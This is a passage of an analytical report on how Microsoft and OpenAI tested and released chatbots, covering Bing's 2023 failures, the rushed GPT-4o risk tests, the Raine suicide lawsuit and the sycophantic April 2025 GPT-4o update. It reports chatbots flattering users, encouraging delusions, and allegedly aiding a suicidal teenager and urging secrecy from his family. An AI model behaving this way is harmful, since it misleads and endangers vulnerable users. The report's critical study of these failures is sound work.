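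Microsoft's testers guessed that people would use Bing like a search engine, asking a few questions and leaving. The company admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using it for "social entertainment". In a post that a reader quoted on AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter, Parakhin called the failure a "genuine surprise" and said that his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI). A declaration of love is not a security breach, and it may not contain any inaccuracy that a search result could expose. Microsoft's automated tests might therefore not have flagged Roose's conversation even if they had run long enough to produce it.

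Conversation length does not explain all of Bing's failures. The *Avatar* argument began with a mistake about the date, and a test of whether Bing could accept correction might have revealed the problem. Microsoft also had reason to expect trouble from users provoking the chatbot. In 2016 it had taken its chatbot Tay off Twitter in less than a day after users got it to post racist messages, and Scott described that failure as a catalyst for the company's later work on safety.

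### A fix in ten days, or in twelve weeks

On 17 February, ten days after the launch and a day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. Bing cleared the conversation after each session so that it could not affect the next one. Microsoft's announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, noted that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

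Microsoft could impose the cap quickly because it only had to end conversations before the trouble usually began, without working out why Bing professed love or retraining it to stop. Users lost the long conversations that some of them liked best, and Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings. By the following Tuesday, Microsoft was raising the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

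Microsoft fixed the problem soon after the launch, and the waiting list had limited the number of people affected. But the fix came 86 days after the complaint in India. Microsoft lost most of the benefit of its small public trial because the complaint went to a support forum where nobody connected it with the product about to launch.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most advanced models before release. In October 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, Microsoft described the board to the British government as part of its safeguards (Microsoft, 2023). It later emerged that Microsoft had already bypassed the board at least once by then.

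A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Summarising the findings, the Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft had earlier denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but confirmed it after the New Yorker article appeared. The admission is the strongest evidence in the affair, because Microsoft gained nothing by making it.

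Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reported that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. If so, Altman may not have known about it when the board met, though his silence looks like another case of telling the directors too little. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

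It is unclear whether the person who complained in November 2022 was talking to GPT-4 or to one of the older models Microsoft had been running in India. Either way, the board might have missed the insults, as Microsoft's own testers did. But a review would at least have given someone outside the Bing team a reason to ask what users in India were saying.

### What witnesses said under oath

The safety board came up again in May 2026, this time in an allegation about Altman at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. She said this was incorrect.

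McCauley said in her deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, unnecessary. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Sarkari Forms' copy of a Business Insider report, gives this account and places the launch in India. It probably combines two separate episodes, Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 and the later argument about GPT-4 Turbo. The Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site that also covered that day in court, described the GPT-4 Turbo allegation without mentioning India.

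Murati's testimony carries more weight than McCauley's on this point because she was describing something Altman had said to her. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to discredit him. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review, but a false statement about the lawyers' advice does not prove that.

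Molo put that version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Asked to assume it was true, Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A good argument for this view is that if executives may skip a review whenever they expect a model to pass, the review will take place only when they are already worried, and it cannot catch problems they have failed to foresee. The counterargument is that GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model already in public use, and a company that repeats every test for every variant will have less time to test the new models that need it most.

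Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company had become more focused on products and had closed both of its teams working on long-term safety, including her own. About half of her colleagues on that team left instead of taking other jobs there. Musk's side had called her, but she also said that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in 2023 because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

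Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected Musk's central claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity". Six days later the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone had bypassed the safety board, and it made no finding on whether OpenAI had tested its models properly before releasing them.

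## The GPT-4o launch, May 2024: one week for the risk tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it soon became the main model in ChatGPT. The "o" stood for "omni", because a single model could handle text, sound and images. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. The parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT now cite the one-week testing period in their lawsuit against the company.

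OpenAI had taken far longer over GPT-4. It finished training that model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after spending what it said were six months making it safer and better aligned. Those months included further training as well as tests, and Microsoft gave Bing users a version of the model five weeks before OpenAI released it. GPT-4o was also a smaller step. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), it matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and its voice brought most of the new risks. That was a reason for a shorter round of tests, though not necessarily one as short as a week. Competition had also grown. No rival had a public chatbot to match GPT-4 while OpenAI was holding it back, but by spring 2024 Google and Anthropic were both selling models of roughly the same quality.

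### A launch date before the tests

The Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. They described the tests for catastrophic risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then new. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, so on paper the tests could block a release.

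OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. Before testing began, the company invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three sources complained that OpenAI had planned it without knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass the tests but were dismayed that the company was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

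Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, told the Post that one week had been enough time to complete the tests. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team was rethinking its whole approach.

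He also described how the team had prepared. In April, he saw that time would be short and spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

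The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to have some version of GPT-4o to launch whatever the tests found. But a bad result would probably have changed which version OpenAI launched, not when. The advisory group's review was also one of the steps where OpenAI saved time.

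GPT-4o passed the tests. OpenAI reported in August that it had scored low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. Nobody has shown those scores to be wrong. The hurry is worrying mainly because of what it suggests about how OpenAI would handle a future model that should fail. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Post that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies.

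### Ten weeks of red teaming

OpenAI's account of the testing seems at first to contradict the Post's. The company wrote in its system card that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June 2024, so the earliest had about ten weeks before the launch.

Both figures can be right because they refer to different work. The red teamers explored unfinished versions of the model, looking for new kinds of harm and trying out safeguards as OpenAI built them. The preparedness team was measuring a few dangerous abilities in a near-final version, so it had to wait for that version. Its representative told the Post that the plan was to start "the moment we have the model".

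So it would be wrong to say that OpenAI gave GPT-4o only one week of safety testing. The ten weeks are less reassuring than they sound, though. OpenAI divided the red teaming into four phases:

1. Ten people tried early versions in single exchanges, using sound and text.
2. Thirty people tested versions with early safeguards, in both single exchanges and longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five people tested improved safeguards in longer conversations.
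4. Sixty-five people held real-time conversations with near-final versions through the voice mode of the iPhone app.

OpenAI did not give dates for the phases, and testing continued for about six weeks after the launch. Some of the most realistic testing may therefore have happened after ChatGPT's users already had the text model. Much of the testing also focused on voice, including whether the model might imitate a user's voice or identify a speaker.

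OpenAI did delay the voice feature for testing. Held said the company had kept back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the new voice mode had been delayed until the autumn. OpenAI seems to have moved more cautiously on the part of GPT-4o it considered new than on the text model, which resembled one already in use.

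### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike, who had helped build ChatGPT, resigned from OpenAI a few days after the GPT-4o launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than today's. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, although OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing resources to such research.

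The timing of these departures only weakly supports the lawsuit's portrayal of them as an exodus set off by the rushed launch. According to the Post, Sutskever had been absent since Altman's return as chief executive the previous November. The plaintiffs also quote William Saunders, a research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had resigned in February, three months before GPT-4o came out, so he was describing an earlier practice.

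Leike's statement is good evidence about the company's priorities because he resigned from a senior post. But he was describing a long-running conflict over culture and resources, and a different team ran the week of tests.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyers at Edelson PC quote many of his conversations with ChatGPT in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help him write a note to his parents.

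The Raines blame the launch for part of this. They allege that in spring 2024 Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to 13 May, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. They also allege that on 8 May OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it to keep the conversation going. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported that the family's lawyers now accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, a change that could increase the damages.

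The hurried tests could have contributed to Adam's death only if the launch date shortened them and longer tests would probably have exposed the fault. OpenAI would then have had to act on what it found. The fault must also have remained in the version Adam was using eleven months later. The allegation about Google would explain why OpenAI hurried, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

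That allegation is plausible but unproven. The launch came one day before Google's event, whose date was public, and OpenAI had already brought forward ChatGPT's release because of a rumour. But the complaint cites no source for the original schedule or for Altman's decision, and the Post gave no reason for the date. Internal emails or a project calendar could settle the matter if they emerge in the lawsuit.

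The evidence that the launch date shortened the tests is much stronger, because OpenAI's own representative called the timing "squeezed". But the Raines' complaint goes further than the Post's reporting. Their lawyers say that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation" into a week. The Post did not report how long the company had originally meant the tests to take, or that Altman had personally overruled anyone.

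### Would longer tests have found the fault?

The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week had almost nothing to do with what happened to Adam Raine. They covered whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, persuade people, or act without human control. The persuasion tests came closest, but they measured whether the model could change people's political opinions. Even if OpenAI had spent six months on these tests, they would not have covered how ChatGPT answered a suicidal teenager.

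Other parts of OpenAI's testing did cover self-harm. Outside red teamers tried to get harmful content on it from the model, and the company later wrote in a post on sensitive conversations that suicide and self-harm had long been among its baseline safety measures. The Raines' lawyers found a problem with how OpenAI had measured these risks. In August 2025 it published results for GPT-5 alongside comparable figures for GPT-4o. The lawyers infer from these that the company had originally tested GPT-4o on single questions, where it scored perfectly on requests for self-harm instructions. In longer conversations, its success rate fell to 73.5%.

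The two tests used different material, so length may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI came close to confirming the diagnosis in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might mention a suicide hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later.

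OpenAI had fifteen months' warning, from Bing's hostile replies in February 2023, that short tests could miss faults in long conversations. Its red teamers did hold longer conversations with GPT-4o, so the Raines' lawyers exaggerate when they suggest that OpenAI tested the model almost entirely with isolated prompts. But exploring long conversations does not produce a score for them, and a perfect score on single questions could easily have given false comfort.

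This looks mainly like a fault in the design of the tests rather than in the time allowed for them. A team with more time might have built better tests, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had planned a long-conversation test for GPT-4o and dropped it to meet the launch date.

Even if OpenAI had found the weakness, it might still have launched GPT-4o. Its fallback was an earlier version of the same model, which could well have had the same weakness. When the company acknowledged the weakness in August 2025, it kept GPT-4o available. In their amended complaint two months later, the Raines objected that OpenAI still had not withdrawn the model or restricted its use by minors.

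### The guidance of 8 May

The allegation about self-harm guidance links the launch more directly to Adam's conversations, because it concerns what OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do. Under guidelines from July 2022, the model was to refuse requests that included those for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), dated 8 May, took a different approach to mental health. It says ChatGPT should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and point them to crisis services, and that it "should not change or quit the conversation".

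The 2022 rule covered content that promotes self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines take it to be. A user who admits to feeling hopeless is not asking for such content. OpenAI also kept a firm rule in the new guidance that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME that the two instructions contradict each other. They are compatible in principle, because a person can keep listening to someone in distress while refusing to discuss methods. But a language model may fail to follow both after hundreds of supportive messages.

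The document may not have shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI described it as a first draft that it had "not yet used" in its current form, though parts came from earlier training guidance. The company also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If so, the published text largely described existing practice and did not result from the race with Google. However, OpenAI made the claim about its training on the day the Raines sued, and it has an obvious interest in the earlier date.

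The guidance does not confirm the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's motive was to keep people using ChatGPT for longer. An abrupt refusal could leave someone in a crisis feeling more alone. But in September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to real help. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not restore the old refusal rule.

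OpenAI changed the guidance again in February 2025, two months before Adam died. It left self-harm off a list of disallowed content but kept the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm. The company had also updated GPT-4o several times since the launch, so Adam was not using exactly the model that testers examined in May 2024. The update that made ChatGPT notorious for flattery came two weeks after his death.

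If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI also had a chance to intervene while Adam was using ChatGPT. The Raines say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company never stopped a conversation. Better monitoring might have helped him even if the pre-launch tests had missed the problem.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it. In the filing, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam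 Raine* (2025), OpenAI said he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. Its lawyers argued that he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI also complained that the Raines had quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed (OpenAI, 2025). The hundred referrals are important evidence, but they do not settle the dispute, because the Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and say that it then kept answering his questions.

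OpenAI maintained that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news report reposted by 1001rss. If so, that testing did not prevent ChatGPT from giving the answers quoted in the lawsuit. The company also invoked Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. Whether the law covers text that a company's own model writes is a separate question from whether anyone tested the model properly.

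### The cases in late 2026

The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge ordered on 3 February 2026 that twelve lawsuits be coordinated, and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. The petition covered eight of the suits, all claiming that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

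The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. Not all of them can be about the GPT-4o launch, since one concerns a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model.

The two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, under which they must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. The week of testing would matter less to that claim, but it would still matter to their negligence claims and to the Raines' allegation that the company knowingly put users at risk.

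Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) blames a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT on the company's drive to win the AI race, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists insufficient safety testing between releases among these states' complaints. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent findings about how OpenAI tests its models.

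The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. To win on that claim, they would have to show that those assurances were misleading, but not that another month of testing in 2024 would have saved anyone's life.

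## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval overrules expert testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to praise almost anything its users told it. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Before the launch, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said that the new version felt off, but the company released it because users in an A/B test had preferred it.

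Competition affected the update mainly through what OpenAI chose to measure. Neither OpenAI nor The New York Times, which investigated the episode, linked the release date to a rival's launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues did not see why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of a new version's success.

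### From thumbs-up to flattery

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may click it when a reply is right or merely when it pleases them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

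A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- candid reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

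The flattering reply scores higher once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.2, or when *w* is above about 0.29. Approval can therefore decide the outcome even when the main signal has more than twice its weight. The threshold is this low because users in the example rate the flattering reply 0.5 higher, while the main signal scores the candid reply only 0.2 higher. Training repeatedly rewards the higher-scoring kind of reply, so even a narrow lead can change how a model behaves.

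OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought the combination might have made the model too flattering. To illustrate this with the same invented numbers, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.20, and an unrelated change makes the main signal penalize flattery slightly less.

| Illustrative version | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
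|---|---|---|
| Starting point, *w* = 0.20 | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| Only the weight on approval rises, to 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| Only the main signal's score for flattery rises, to 0.65 | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| Both changes | 0.700 | 0.713 |

A team that tested either change separately would find that the model still gave candid answers rather than flattering ones. It would discover the problem only by testing the combined model for flattery.

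OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users usually click thumbs-up just after reading a reply, so the click cannot record whether the advice turned out badly a month later.

User approval may not have been the whole cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published every stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the later training on people's preferences. That later training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. None of the models was ChatGPT, and their preference training did not use clicks from hundreds of millions of people. But the finding suggests that removing the thumbs signal would not have made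 GPT-4o candid. It also puts more of the responsibility on OpenAI, which chose the training examples and decided how much weight to give users' clicks.

### The A/B test and the "vibe check"

OpenAI A/B tested the handful of candidates that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

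The A/B test measured thumbs clicks, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use, all of which flattery could improve. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so its success in the test showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good for users.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the "vibe check" on HH. One member told the Times that the team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and over-the-top in how it validated users. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's Slack to discuss the sycophancy.

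OpenAI gave a different account, writing that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers had been more worried about a change in tone and style. Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves and passed on only a vague objection. If the three employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified sycophancy by name before the launch.

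OpenAI had no test that could have quantified this suspicion. It had already instructed its model not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, and it was working on ways to measure sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Without such a test, the people deciding on the launch had to weigh favourable figures from users against the testers' unease. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

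Their choice had some justification. Judgements of tone are partly a matter of taste, and people who have spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike any new one. A company that let every misgiving outweigh good results would rarely release anything. But HH was an update to a product that already worked, so waiting a week would have done little harm. OpenAI could have used the time to read a few hundred conversations from the A/B test and count how often the model flattered people.

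### The rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI called the changes to the model's replies "subtle" and said they made it more proactive in guiding conversations.

Users complained immediately. OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, as a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about a day because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to Fortune, Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users were back on the older version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

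OpenAI withdrew HH very quickly by the standards of most product recalls. This supports the argument that a company can correct a chatbot after release, at least when the fault is as conspicuous as HH's flattery, which was so crude that people shared screenshots and laughed at it.

### The version that came back

OpenAI restored the version it had released on 27 March, which staff called GG, but that version also had a sycophancy problem. On 27 April, before the rollback began, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT's personality too sycophantic and annoying. His criticism covered GG as well as HH.

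According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. According to the release notes, the March update wrote cleaner code, handled complex technical problems better and followed instructions more accurately. An earlier version, from January, would have lacked those improvements. OpenAI had combined personality and ability in a single model, so it could not restore the earlier personality without losing some of the new ability.

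GG then served as the default for hundreds of millions of people until August. It had also been the current version when Adam Raine died on 11 April. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt to reduce the flattery, but conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt affects a model's replies less than further training does. It also reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that might draw out flattery. The latest GPT-4o, which people were still using months after the rollback, scored 0.145, nearly three times the new default model's 0.052.

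Public complaints worked as a warning for HH but much less well for GG. People who notice a chatbot's flattery may find it irritating and complain, but those who believe it have no reason to, and they are probably the users most at risk.

### Nearly 50 crises

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from some of those users, who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails came before HH, so the four days in April cannot explain them.

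The Times later found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

These cases are serious, but they do not show how common such crises are or how many ChatGPT caused. The reporters were looking for people in crisis, and some people become delusional without using a chatbot. The count also combines different versions of GPT-4o, so it cannot show how much harm came from either update. Still, in the published exchanges ChatGPT encouraged delusions for hours at a time, which could plausibly make them worse.

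OpenAI could not have given a better estimate that spring, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not signs of distress. After GPT-5 came out, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Both estimates are based on how people appeared in their conversations and do not identify the cause.

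Some OpenAI staff had expected this kind of trouble. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there in 2020, told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, many users of Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, fell in love with their chatbots. Krueger found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about eating disorders and suicide.

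### The study of 981 people

OpenAI also had early results from its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the person's life.

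People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups did slightly better than those who typed, but this advantage shrank or disappeared among heavier users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries simplified these results when they reported that voice made no difference.

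The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT made anyone lonelier. The researchers assigned participants to voice or text but let them decide how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might have both felt lonelier and used the chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season caused both declines.

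It is weaker still as evidence about the April update. The researchers ran the experiment in autumn 2024, before GG or HH existed. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, while some of the people in the Times investigation talked with ChatGPT for many hours a day. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), may help explain the difference. It analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An A/B test that averages over all users can easily miss effects on that group.

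The safety researchers drew one practical idea from the study, which was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed until reports emerged months later of how badly some users had been affected. The critics were right about the study's limits, but a reminder to take a break has few drawbacks and needs less proof than a medicine would.

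### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default. This time the company rated replies for sycophancy during training and used the rating as a reward signal to penalize flattery. In early A/B tests with real users before the full launch, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

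A model trained against a rating may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the rating measures, so OpenAI's figures may overstate the improvement. But psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer when they compared it with GPT-4o in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the user's condition. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, the same weakness seen earlier in Bing and GPT-4o.

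Many users called GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

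There was a humane case for bringing GPT-4o back, since suddenly removing something people depend on can also hurt them. But the people who asked for it were probably more attached to it than most users, and OpenAI gave them back a model it had just measured as far more sycophantic than its replacement.

OpenAI then tried to make its newer models more appealing. In October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again. Users could soon choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Also in October, Turley warned staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and circulated a growth target. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

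A chatbot can be warm without flattering people, for example by kindly telling someone that their business plan will fail. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), a comparison of later models, suggests that OpenAI had partly managed to separate warmth from flattery. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released that March, ranked around the middle for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. Many of the models flattered people more over personal conflicts than over conflicts at work.

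OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still have been hundreds of thousands of people if the figure covered all ChatGPT users. Developers could still use other versions, but according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the version that followed ChatGPT's updates was due to be removed four days later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users had started making their own replacements.

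### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback OpenAI promised several changes to the way it launched updates. The company's later publications show what happened to some of them.

| Promise of May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Done for GPT-5; no such test listed for the GPT-5.6 update of August 2026 |
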